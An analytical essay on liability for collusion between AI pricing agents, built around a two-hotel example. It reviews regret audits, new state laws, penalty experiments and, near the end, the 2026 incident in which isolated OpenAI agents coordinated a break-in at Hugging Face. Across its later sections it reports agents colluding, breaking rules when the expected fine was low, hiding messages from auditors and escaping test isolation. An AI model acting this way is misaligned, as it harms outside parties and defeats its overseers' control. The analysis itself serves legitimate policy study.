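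The audit may also need a lot of data. Suppose A's agent charges each of its two prices at least 5 per cent of the time, and the auditor wants to be 95 per cent sure of failing a hotel whose regret is 1,350 a night. By the formula in the 2025 paper, about 27 million nights of data would be enough, which is more than 70,000 years. An online shop that chose a new price every second would generate the same amount of data in about ten months. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, so a real audit might need far less. Still, Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that their method is better suited to online markets with frequent sales.

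Costs are a further problem, because the seller knows them and the auditor may not. Hartline and colleagues would pass a seller if its regret is low at any plausible cost. For Hotel A, which charges 130 while B does too, the result depends heavily on the range of costs the auditor accepts:

| Assumed cost of serving a room | A's regret per night |
|---|---|
| 40 (the true cost) | 1,350 |
| 50 | 700 |
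| 61 | 0 |

At a cost of 61, the 65 extra rooms filled by charging 100 would no longer make up for the lower margin. An auditor who thought this cost plausible would have to pass A.

The same thing happened in a simulation that Hartline and colleagues ran. In each of 100 runs, two Q-learning agents competed for a million rounds. They usually ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit at its true cost but pass if the auditor believed that its cost could be 0.3. Hartline and colleagues suggest that investigators narrow the range of possible costs by studying the market, and that suppliers could be required to log the cost each customer enters.

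### High prices with little regret

Rival sellers cannot all keep prices high and pass the audit if the auditor knows their true costs and measures calibrated regret. They can if the auditor measures best-in-hindsight regret instead, or overestimates their costs. Hartline and colleagues accept that a seller may also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less.

A seller can pass a test for low calibrated regret while its customers still overpay, if a rival that fails the test keeps prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, the seller that learns can have low calibrated regret, and its unresponsive rival would fail the test.

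An agent can also fail the audit without colluding, because any agent that prices badly has high regret. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) treats this as useful because it lets a regulator identify faulty algorithms as well as ones that have learned to retaliate. That is reasonable when the fault raises prices, as when an agent has an outdated estimate of what 100 would earn. But the measure also counts profit that a seller gives up by charging too little. If an owner keeps rates at 100 out of loyalty to regular guests when the hotel would earn more at 130, the hotel would fail an audit meant to protect those guests. A legislature could avoid this by counting only the profit a seller could have gained by lowering its price. A hotel that charges 100 would then also not have to try 130. However, Hartline and colleagues' proofs are for the full measure.

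### Auditing a language model whose instructions change

Hartline and colleagues judge the record of a particular run, not the algorithm that produced it. They imagine a seller that flips a coin to choose between a colluding program and a competing one. If the seller ends up running the competing program, it passes the audit, even if the auditor knows about the coin flip.

This approach should suit language models, because the auditor doesn't have to understand the model or keep a working copy of it. If Hotel A's supplier rewrites the instructions in June and changes the model in September, A's prices and sales for the whole year are still on record. An auditor using Harrington's tests would have to repeat them after each change, because even a few lines of instructions can affect prices.

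No known audit has applied this method to a language-model agent, and several steps would be difficult. The auditor needs the probability that the agent would choose each price, which a language model does not normally output. A's supplier could estimate these probabilities by running the agent 100 times a night on the same information and counting how often it chose each price. Hartline and colleagues show that an auditor can work from the prices alone if the agent's behaviour changes slowly, but a new model or a rewritten instruction may change it overnight.

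A yearly average could hide a harmful change. If A competes for eleven months and then, under new instructions, keeps its price at 130 for a month, its regret over the year averages about 113 a night, which might be below the threshold. The auditor could assess each version separately, but would then have less data on each and need a larger margin for error. A supplier that changed the instructions every week might never produce enough data for a reliable result. Under Hartline and colleagues' rule, a seller with too little data fails. This removes the advantage of frequent changes, but would also penalise a supplier that updates its agent for good reasons.

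Language models may also experiment too little to pass. In Lee's experiment, some stopped adjusting their prices after about 30 rounds. The supplier could solve this outside the model, with a simple program that occasionally replaces the agent's price with a random one and records the result.

### The laws on shared software

Legislators have so far chosen a narrower approach. In October 2025, California's *AB 325* amended the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law. The bill prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits anyone who uses or distributes such an algorithm from coercing others into adopting its recommended price.

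The statute defines a common pricing algorithm as any method "used by two or more persons" that uses competitor data to recommend or influence a price (quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability*). Alston & Bird (2025) note that it makes no exception for public data. Hotel A's agent could therefore qualify, because it reads B's public rates and its supplier has sold it to other hotels. Meeting the definition doesn't by itself make anyone liable. The conspiracy rule still requires an agreement. The coercion rule does not, but nobody has coerced either hotel. The statute does not define coercion, but Alston & Bird infer from the legislative history that it covers penalties for refusing a recommended price. A supplier that charged Hotel A for each override might break the coercion rule, even if its recommended prices were competitive.

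An earlier draft went further. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would have prohibited using a common pricing algorithm if the user knew, or should have known, that someone else used it for similar products. Violators would have been jointly and severally liable. This rule would have needed neither an agreement nor an intention to collude, but it would not have covered the coordination between the two hotels' agents, because A and B used different ones. Hotel A could have been liable because a third hotel used the same software, even if both charged 100.

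The final law may help the guest more through its rules of procedure. Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) explains that a claimant no longer has to allege facts that exclude the possibility of independent action. The change applies to every conspiracy claim under the Cartwright Act, whether or not it involves software. Davis Polk's *AB 325 and SB 763* (Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith) sums up the law as "same prohibited conduct, new lower pleading standard". A guest whose only evidence is two high prices still has to make an agreement plausible, but has a better chance of obtaining the agents' logs in discovery. If the logs show no contact, the guest loses anyway. Morgan Lewis adds that federal courts might not apply the lower standard to claims under California law.

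New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, covers only rented homes. It applies to software that collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them and recommends rents or other terms. Suppliers may not provide such software to help landlords avoid competing, and landlords who knowingly or recklessly follow its recommendations are treated as colluding. In practice, proof that landlords used the software can replace proof that they spoke to one another. RealPage challenged the law in federal court in November 2025, arguing that its recommendations are speech protected by the First Amendment and that the law restricts advice based on public as well as private data.

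The US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, proposed in the same month, sets more detailed limits on data. RealPage may not use competitors' private data when its software calculates a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least twelve months old, and the models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents and accept a court-appointed monitor.

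None of these rules reaches the two hotels:

| Rule | Why it misses the two hotels |
|---|---|
| California, conspiracy | Nobody agreed to anything |
| California, coercion | Nobody put pressure on either hotel |
| New York | They do not rent out homes |
| RealPage settlement | It binds only RealPage, and the agents use no private data |

The answer would be less clear if the hotels were New York landlords, because "collecting" rents from two landlords might include reading them on a public website. That interpretation would greatly widen the law, since a landlord might then break it by using software that checked the neighbours' advertised rents and undercut them.

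Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, object to all these measures on technical grounds. They call information valuable if a player earns more by acting on it than by repeating any single action. They prove that an agent with vanishing calibrated regret, playing against any of a broad class of opponents that change their behaviour gradually, cannot always avoid generating such information. They conclude that a law against all implicit exchange of information between algorithms would prohibit the kind of learning that leads to competitive prices.

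The proof uses specially constructed games, and Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that several kinds of agent reach the standard competitive result in particular pricing games. They also describe the laws too broadly. California and New York regulate shared software, and neither requires separately run agents to stop learning from public prices. Their argument is a better objection to extending those laws to require that the two hotels' agents be fully independent of each other.

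### Repairing a market without blaming anyone

A competition authority could also intervene in a market without finding that anyone broke the law. Under the UK's Enterprise Act 2002, the Competition and Markets Authority can open a market investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a feature of a market harms competition. Sellers' conduct counts as a feature, whether or not it is lawful. If the investigators confirm the harm, they can order changes, including the sale of part of a business.

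The authority's predecessor used this power against tacit collusion between people in 2014. It found that the three largest cement producers in Great Britain were coordinating, although it did not find that they had agreed to. It required one of them, Lafarge Tarmac, to sell a cement plant, and it restricted the publication of recent market data. It also stopped producers from sending all their customers the same letter announcing a price rise, because such letters had helped each producer see what the others were planning.

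Germany introduced a similar power in 2023, in Section 32f of its competition act. After a sector inquiry, the Federal Cartel Office can declare a significant and continuing disruption of competition and order remedies, without finding that any firm broke the law. The section lists uniform or coordinated conduct as one possible disruption. The office can break up a dominant firm as a last resort. In 2025 it opened its first proceeding under the section, into price reporting in the wholesale fuel trade.

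Section 32f poorly suits a case of two hotels in one town. The disruption must affect a national market or several smaller ones, and it must usually have lasted three years, during which the hotels' guests would overpay by about 5.6 million. The power would be more useful if the same pattern appeared in many towns, as it might if a few suppliers sold agents to most hotels.

Neither power compensates guests who have already overpaid, and both raise Turner's question of what to order again. Room rates have to stay public because guests need to see them, so the cement remedy would not work. Slowing the agents down might not work either. Even if the hotels could change their rates only once a year, an interest rate of 10 per cent would give them a discount factor of about 0.91, far above the 0.45 they need to sustain a rate of 130. Slower changes might stop the agents from learning to coordinate,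 but would not make coordination unprofitable.

However, an authority, unlike a judge in a damages case, can try a remedy and replace it if it fails. It could order both suppliers to retrain their agents and then check the hotels' regret over the following months. If the price stayed at 130, it could require the suppliers to add random price changes, which Harrington expects to make coordination harder.

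### What wrong decisions would cost

Suppose experts have a test with Harrington's likelihood ratio of 9, which catches 90 per cent of coordinating pairs of agents and wrongly condemns 10 per cent of the others. If one pair in ten coordinates, the test correctly condemns 9 pairs in every 100 and wrongly condemns another 9. Each correct finding saves guests about 1.86 million a year, so the rule is worth having if each wrong finding costs less than that, as it almost certainly would for hotels of this size.

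If only one pair in 1,000 coordinates, the test would flag about 111 innocent pairs for every guilty one. The rule is worth having only if each wrong finding costs less than about 17,000 a year. Two hotels that gave up useful software would together lose more than that if each had one more empty room a night as a result. The case for a ban therefore depends on how many pairs coordinate, which is still unknown.

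The overcharge is also larger than the loss to society, because most of it moves from the guests to the hotels. Society loses at least 1,800 a night from the 30 rooms that stand empty at a price of 130, since the hotels would have earned 60 on each. Someone who cares only about this loss would accept fewer wrongful findings than someone who also wants guests to keep their money.

The penalty could depend on how reliable the test is. Treble damages after one failed audit would be far too harsh, because the auditor may have used the wrong cost figure. A mistaken order to change the agent would do much less harm. The Federal Trade Commission can issue such orders under Section 5, and guests cannot sue under that section, so a wrong finding would not directly expose the hotels to treble damages. If a hotel ignored an order and its agent's regret stayed high, a court would have much better grounds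 for making the hotel pay.

Hotels could start keeping the necessary records before any legislature decides on a ban. For each night, they would need to record the price, the rooms sold, the cost entered into the agent, and the version of the model and its instructions. A supplier could log this automatically for its customers, far more cheaply than each hotel could run price trials. With these records from many towns, an authority could estimate how often separately run agents coordinate, and so judge whether a ban would do more good than harm.

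## Would liability change what the agents do?

Suppose a legislature bans what the two agents do, so that the hotels can be liable for charging 130. The threat of liability might lower the price in two ways. Managers and suppliers might choose and supervise their agents differently, or the agents might take the rule into account when they set prices. Agents do not pay damages, so the second way works only if someone gives the agent the rule or the penalty in a form it can respond to.

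### The penalty that removes the gain

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational person obeys a rule when the penalty, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is greater than the gain from breaking it (recounted in Okamoto, Erol and Erol, *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, 2026).

Each hotel gains 1,650 a night at a price of 130, or 602,250 a year. If the chance of having to pay is 10 per cent, the penalty for a year of collusion must exceed 6,022,500. Ordinary damages fall short of this:

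| What Hotel A owes for one year | Amount | Chance of paying at which A gains nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Its own gain | 602,250 | 100% |
| Half the overcharge | 930,750 | 65% |
| Half the overcharge, trebled | 2,792,250 | 22% |
| The whole overcharge, trebled | 5,584,500 | 11% |

Even if A had to pay treble damages to both hotels' guests, a 10 per cent chance of paying would leave collusion slightly profitable. A public fine would have to remove the remaining profit.

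The form of the penalty matters too. A fixed fine of 6 million is the same whether the hotels charge 110 or 130, so hotels that have decided to risk it have no reason to keep their price down. Damages grow with the overcharge and with every night it lasts. Garra cites a 2005 model by Harrington in which fixed fines alone leave a cartel's long-run price unchanged, while higher damages or a higher chance of detection lower it. In that model, though, the cartel's members choose its price, which neither hotel manager has done.

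### When the manager does not know

Manager A never decides to collude, so a penalty cannot change that decision, but A does decide which agent to buy, whether to test it and whether to leave it running. Suppose, as before, that one in ten pairs of agents coordinates, and that a test costing 50,000 detects nine in ten of the pairs that do. Suppose also that the law imposes the penalty whether or not A knew about the coordination, and that A replaces any agent that fails the test.

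With a penalty of 6,022,500, A has no reason to buy the test. The expected penalty only cancels the gain from collusion, so discovering the collusion would save A nothing. The test finds a coordinating agent 9 per cent of the time, so each discovery must save A about 556,000 to cover the cost of testing, which requires a penalty above about 11.6 million. If the supplier spreads that cost over 200 customers and A pays only 250, a penalty of about 6.05 million is enough.

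Hotel A earns about 2.8 million a year at a price of 130 and might be unable to pay either sum. Any part of a penalty that exceeds what a firm can pay does not add to deterrence, because the owners can let the firm go bankrupt.

A duty to test would be easier to enforce, because an inspector can ask to see the test report. By not testing, A saves 50,000 and keeps about 54,000 in expected gains that the test would have ended. If inspectors checked every hotel, a fine of slightly more than 104,000 would therefore be enough to make A test, provided that A also had to replace an agent that failed the test.

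Test reports and price logs make a manager who keeps a failing agent more likely to have to pay. If they made payment certain, the necessary penalty would fall from about 6 million to about 602,000. Hotels would still need to monitor their agents after testing, because an update at either hotel could change how the two agents respond to each other.

### Why a manager might prefer not to look

Under a rule that penalises only managers who know that their agents are colluding, the same 104,000 becomes a reward for not finding out. A manager who does not test keeps any gain from collusion without risking a penalty, while one who tests pays for the test and may then have to give up the gain. Even if the supplier offered the test free, A would be about 54,000 a year better off refusing it.

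The doctrine of wilful blindness does not remove a manager's incentive to avoid testing an agent, because a manager who has just bought one usually has no reason for suspicion. Suppliers have a similar incentive, since a failed test in their files is evidence of what they knew.

A legislature could tell courts to presume that a firm knew what a required test would have shown if the firm skipped it. It could also protect a hotel from claims over earlier nights if the hotel tests its agent, replaces it when it fails and reports the result. Testing would then put only A's future gains at risk, but guests could not recover what they had already overpaid.

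### Written rules and enforced fines

Once a penalty persuades Manager A, someone still has to change the agent. A Q-learning agent responds only to the profit figures it receives, so a judgment three years later never affects its table. A language model can also read a rule in its instructions. Two recent experiments compare written rules with penalties that reduce the agent's profit.

*Institutional AI* describes an experiment in which pairs of language models acted as firms, each choosing how much of two products to make. The more they made in total, the lower the price. In this kind of market, called Cournot competition, firms can collude by dividing the products between them. The researchers tested six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including pairs of the same model. They ran each pairing 15 times under each of three conditions: no rules, a ban on collusion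 written into the instructions, and enforced sanctions.

A program enforced the sanctions by checking the market figures every round for signs of coordination, such as one firm dominating a product. It issued warnings, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, and it could suspend a firm from the market. Firms that stopped dividing the market could earn credits to reduce their fines. Each round's instructions included a notice of the firms' current standing under the sanctions.

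The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 for market division. The average was 3.10 with no rules, 3.02 with the written ban and 1.82 with enforcement. Half the runs without rules scored 4, compared with 44 per cent under the written ban and 6 per cent under enforcement. The written ban lowered the average from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT.

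The enforcement result is less conclusive than it looks, because the program punished nearly the same patterns the score measures. If both firms had cut their output of both products equally, prices would have risen but the score would have been 0. Total profits were 16 per cent lower than without rules, which suggests that the firms competed more, but part of the drop came from the fines.

The program also enforced its rules far more reliably than a court could. It imposed 427 fines, and firms received at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs. A certain fine of 35 per cent of Hotel A's nightly profit of 7,650 would cost it 2,678, more than the 1,650 it gains. If the chance of being fined were 10 per cent, even a fine of the whole night's profit would cost the hotel only 765 on average.

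Garra tested a penalty that the agents did not know about, using two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market. In each period, a program set a chance of detection that rose with the market price, multiplied it by each seller's accumulated overcharge, and subtracted the result from the profit shown to that seller. Garra compared this hidden penalty with a written warning that the market was monitored, and with a third seller that charged random prices around the old competitive price. In the results below, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

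| Remedy | Cautious instructions | Exploratory instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Written warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Hidden penalty | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The ranking of the remedies is tentative because each figure comes from only seven runs, and the reported statistical tests compare the two sets of instructions, not the remedies. Adding a third seller lowered prices most, but it also added ordinary competition, which a court cannot do by awarding damages.

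The result of the hidden penalty is the most relevant to liability. A search of the agents' notes found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator, yet prices under the cautious instructions fell almost to the competitive level. Hotel A's supplier could similarly subtract expected damages from the profit figure it gives the agent. If it subtracted more than 1,650 whenever both hotels charged 130, the agent's profit figure would be higher at 100. The supplier has a reason to do this only if its customers expect to pay those damages, so the second route depends on the first.

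Garra's program also had access to the exact competitive price. A supplier would have to estimate it, and a low estimate would penalise the agent for raising rates on a busy weekend.

### What agents do with a stated fine

An agent's supplier could instead describe the penalty in the agent's instructions. Okamoto and colleagues tested this with twelve language models, each acting as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required the company to use certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner. The researchers repeated each request 25 times.

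When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48 per cent for Gemma 4. With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, Gemini again complied every time. Its behaviour was consistent with Becker's model, in which offenders weigh the expected penalty against the gain from breaking the rule.

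Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seemed to treat the fine as a price for being late. Okamoto and colleagues claim that penalty information reduced compliance "substantially across all models tested", but five of the twelve models still complied every time when given the command with a small fine. When the instructions merely mentioned that a regulation existed, half the models complied less when also told that enforcement was weak, and some of the drops were large. Kimi K2.5's compliance, for example, fell from 93 to 40 per cent.

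In *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated people committed fewer crimes as the stated punishment increased. This is compatible with Okamoto and colleagues' result because the two studies had different starting points. The *Law in Silico* simulations started from a statement that offenders rarely get into trouble, whereas Okamoto and colleagues started from a command that did not mention punishment. A small fine can weaken such a command even if larger fines deter more than small ones.

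Other information mattered as much as the fine. With weak enforcement, news that another company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8 to 92 per cent. A judgment against one hotel chain might therefore affect other hotels' agents if it appeared in their instructions. Deadline pressure from an employee lowered compliance, and under weak enforcement no model then complied more than 9 per cent of the time. Adding an instruction to obey all laws, whatever the user asked, restored full compliance in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash.

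These results support the case for keeping records, because in 96 per cent of 6,743 violations the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasons before recommending an uncertified supplier. But whether a supplier is certified is a simple fact, while a pricing agent told not to collude has to decide whether staying at 130 counts as collusion. This may help to explain why the written ban in *Institutional AI* had so little effect.

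Ordinary business language in a prompt can also change what agents do. Fish and colleagues found that a few lines of instructions changed prices, and Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, report a similar effect in a small Cournot experiment with Google's Gemini. Two firms divided the products completely within two rounds when told to seek efficiency, but took five rounds to divide them partially when told to "dominate the market" and undercut each other.

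Jain and Kiran describe only one ten-round test of each wording, and they changed several phrases at once. Specialising may also simply be efficient if each firm makes one product more cheaply, but they do not give the firms' costs. Their recommendation that firms test several wordings in a simulated market before using an agent is still sensible, because a manager cannot easily guess which words are safe. For example, a competition lawyer would normally advise against writing "dominate the market".

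### Training agents not to retaliate

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, changed how Q-learning agents learn by subtracting a penalty from each agent's profit. The penalty is a score multiplied by a penalty rate. The score compares the prices an agent charges after its rival has cut its price with those it charges otherwise. It runs from 0, if the agent behaves the same way in both situations, to 1, if the two sets of prices don't overlap. If Hotel A has been charging 130, the four-row rule makes it charge 100 after a cut by B and 130 otherwise, so it scores 1. An agent that always charges 100 scores 0.

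An agent that always charges 130 also scores 0, so two such agents could keep prices high without retaliating. The penalty alone therefore only partly reduced collusion. Sivachandran and Paleja added invented experiences in which an agent undercuts its rival without retaliation. These raise the agent's estimate of what undercutting earns. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the penalty and the invented experiences together reduced the profit gain from 0.88 to almost zero. The invented experiences had little effect without the penalty.

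With two sellers, a penalty rate of 0.05 did little to change the agents' behaviour, but a rate of 0.2 was enough to change it. Each seller in that market gains about 0.11 per period by moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price, so the agents seem to have stopped retaliating once the penalty could exceed that gain. With three sellers, a rate of 0.2 worked only partly and 0.5 was needed.

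A supplier that trains its own Q-learning agent could adopt this method, and a court might one day consider it a reasonable precaution. The researchers also reduced collusion among agents that used neural networks instead of tables. But they did not test language models, and a hotel that rents access to one cannot change how the developer trained it. Their proof covers only two sellers and only collusion sustained by punishment, not agents that keep prices high because their estimates are out of date. The penalty could also discourage ordinary competition, such as A matching B's price cut to keep its guests.

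In all three studies of market remedies, the agents adjusted to the penalties as they played, but the researchers did not test agents that were trying to evade the penalties. *Institutional AI* leaves such tests for later work and acknowledges that firms might exploit its fixed thresholds, for example by staying just below them. An agent with a longer memory might learn to wait a night before retaliating, and Sivachandran and Paleja's comparison would then miss the retaliation.

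### Agents designed to obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law. A law-following agent would serve its user but refuse to do anything illegal, even on the user's orders. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever the expected benefits outweigh the expected downsides. The henchman resembles American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only because of the consequences he might face. A law-following agent would treat the law itself as a reason to obey.

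O'Keefe and colleagues compare this with a speed bump, which slows drivers through the design of the road. They present it as a complement to liability where penalties give weak protection. They think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, but are unsure which laws agents should follow, how strictly, and in what other settings. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to discuss the idea and its research agenda, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

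A law-following agent at Hotel A would refuse to propose a minimum rate to B's agent, even if Manager A asked it to. That would be useful where agents can exchange messages, since many of the language models in the simulated auction proposed cartels. But the hotels' agents only watch public prices, and under present law they can stay at 130, so a law-following agent and a henchman would charge the same rate. An agent that understood competition law well might even be better at keeping prices high while avoiding anything a court could treat as evidence of an agreement.

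*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may be inadequate for conduct that is harmless when people do it but harmful when AI systems do it faster or at a larger scale. Tacit collusion partly fits this description because pricing agents may sustain it more easily than people do, although it harms buyers even when people do it.

A supplier could try to make the agent follow the purpose of competition law as well as its wording. It might instruct the agent to price as if Hotel B would never respond, an order Breyer doubted a judge could give a manager. If the agent obeyed, it would cut its rate to 100. Once Hotel B's agent cut its rate too, Hotel A would earn 1,650 a night less than before, so its manager would soon remove the instruction unless the law required it.

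If a legislature adopted a definite standard, such as a limit on regret, a law-following agent would have a rule to obey. It could check its prices and sales against that limit every night and lower its prices when it was about to exceed the limit.

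## Which lessons carry over to more capable agents?

A pricing agent can check itself against a limit on regret because its task is to choose a price. More capable agents write software, answer email and deal with other firms' agents, and a single number rarely shows whether they have done harm. The pricing case is a less useful guide to these agents the more its clarity depends on features specific to pricing.

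### What makes pricing tractable

A court examining the two hotels has several advantages. It can compare the actual price with a competitive one. The harm is a sum of money, and the guests can name the firms involved. The agents repeat their conduct every night and leave records of it, and competition law has dealt with high prices for more than a century.

Collusive prices can be compared with the competitive price, though that may be hard to estimate. There is no similar benchmark for how much two agents should cooperate on ordinary office work. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) call the difficulty of telling useful cooperation from harmful collusion the boundary problem.

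When agents share information, the content alone can determine whether the sharing is dangerous. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat server and control of their own machines, and let twenty researchers try to provoke failures for two weeks. In one useful exchange, two agents solved a problem with downloading PDF files by sharing what each had learned. In a dangerous one, an outsider planted a set of rules in one agent's memory, and that agent sent a second agent a link to them without being told to.

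Courts can value a deleted mailbox or a leaked medical record, but less exactly than an overcharge. Often nobody gains from such harm, and then courts can't use the simplest remedy in the hotel example, which is to make each hotel return its extra 1,650 a night.

The responsible firms may also be hard to find. Mukherjee and Chang warn that an agent on a platform such as Moltbook could absorb strategies from thousands of other agents, so that nobody could trace any harm it causes back to one person's choices. Some agents may have no owner. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies.

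Repetition helps both the managers and the court, because Manager A has a new chance to notice the problem every morning and an auditor gets another night of data. Neither benefit exists when the harm is a single accident. Records are less of a problem, because language models produce a great deal of text as they work. But research cited by Idowu and colleagues indicates that the models can hide messages to one another in ordinary writing, so an auditor with a complete log may still miss some of what they exchanged.

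Competition law's long history is a mixed advantage, since that law tolerates tacit collusion. Laws against fraud, hacking and damage to property are often clearer about what they forbid. Rules written for AI are less developed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* notes that the EU's AI Act does not mention the risks of several agents interacting. The paper also describes a Singaporean framework from January 2026 as the first government framework designed specifically for AI agents.

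### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about a trillion dollars and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. A joint report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published that September, describes an investment firm that was using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set the program to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

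High-frequency trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster. In a hypothetical example, if 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the first program sells 900 in the next. If the high-frequency programs then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 30,000 a minute, the first program sells 2,700, even though no new buyer has appeared.

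Experts still disagree about how much each cause contributed, but this account involves no collusion. Prices could collapse without the programs rewarding or punishing one another.

The crash was easier to deal with than the hotels' prices in one respect, because the price a few minutes earlier was an obvious benchmark. The exchanges' rules let them undo clearly mistaken trades, and they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from that benchmark. Quoine had no such right when it cancelled B2C2's trades, and it lost in court.

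Responsibility was much harder to assign. Firms may lawfully sell quickly or buy and resell. Each could say that its program had worked as designed and that prices would have fallen without it. US prosecutors did charge one trader, Navinder Sarao, in connection with the crash, and he pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and spoofing. But spoofing is illegal whether or not a market crashes, so his conviction does not settle who is responsible for an interaction between lawful programs.

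Regulators mainly changed the market instead of looking for someone to blame, much as a competition authority can under a no-fault power. Exchanges began to pause trading in any share whose price moved too far within five minutes. A pause works against a crash because a crash depends on speed, but it would do little about the hotels, whose agents could keep the rate at 130 even if they changed prices only once a year.

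### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. To analyse the transcripts, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the overall picture.

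The messages look much more like a conspiracy than anything the hotels' agents did. Some agents assigned work to others, and agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their tasks. This would not count as an agreement under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which requires separate firms, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI. Liability for hacking does not depend on an agreement, since a person who breaks into a computer alone still commits an offence.

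Having a single operator also makes it easy to tell whose agents did the harm. OpenAI was the model developer, supplier and deployer, so nobody has to divide responsibility between those roles. If 700 firms had each owned one of the attacking agents, each could have argued that the attack would have happened without it. OpenAI cannot argue this, because without its test there would have been no attack. It also held the transcripts and had authority over every agent.

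*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this arrangement singular governance, meaning that one organisation governs all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The two hotels are in an open environment if each sells rooms on its own website. If both sold through one booking platform, the platform could require their agents to keep logs.

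The harm to Hugging Face was harder to foresee than a high room rate. Hotel A's supplier knows what to test for, because a pricing agent can do little except set prices. An agent that writes and runs code could harm anyone whose computer it reaches, and no test can cover every way it might do so.

OpenAI had received warnings before the Hugging Face breach. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and the evaluation continued after another alert on 27 June. The company's training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also accessed the systems of other outside parties, including those of a customer of the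 computing company Modal Labs.

Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* explains that OpenAI had also chosen to run the models without their usual safeguards because it intended them to stay inside the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks. That may be true, but a court judging carelessness would look at what OpenAI knew when it started the evaluation. By July, OpenAI could foresee that its agents might enter someone else's systems, which may be enough for negligence even if it could not predict that 700 of them would do so together.

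### Claims against OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST's central argument is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the nonprofit's complaint against OpenAI relies mainly on two California laws. The state's computer crime statute covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes such access. Under Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

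The Civil Code section stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, but does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Its staff knew that models had left the test environment before, which is different from knowing that agents were breaking into Hugging Face. LASST could argue that the company was wilfully blind, with the warnings from May and June as the best evidence. It could also argue that the agents recognised that the attack was outside their tasks, and that their knowledge counts as OpenAI's. The Civil Code section does not settle whether an agent's knowledge counts as the company's.

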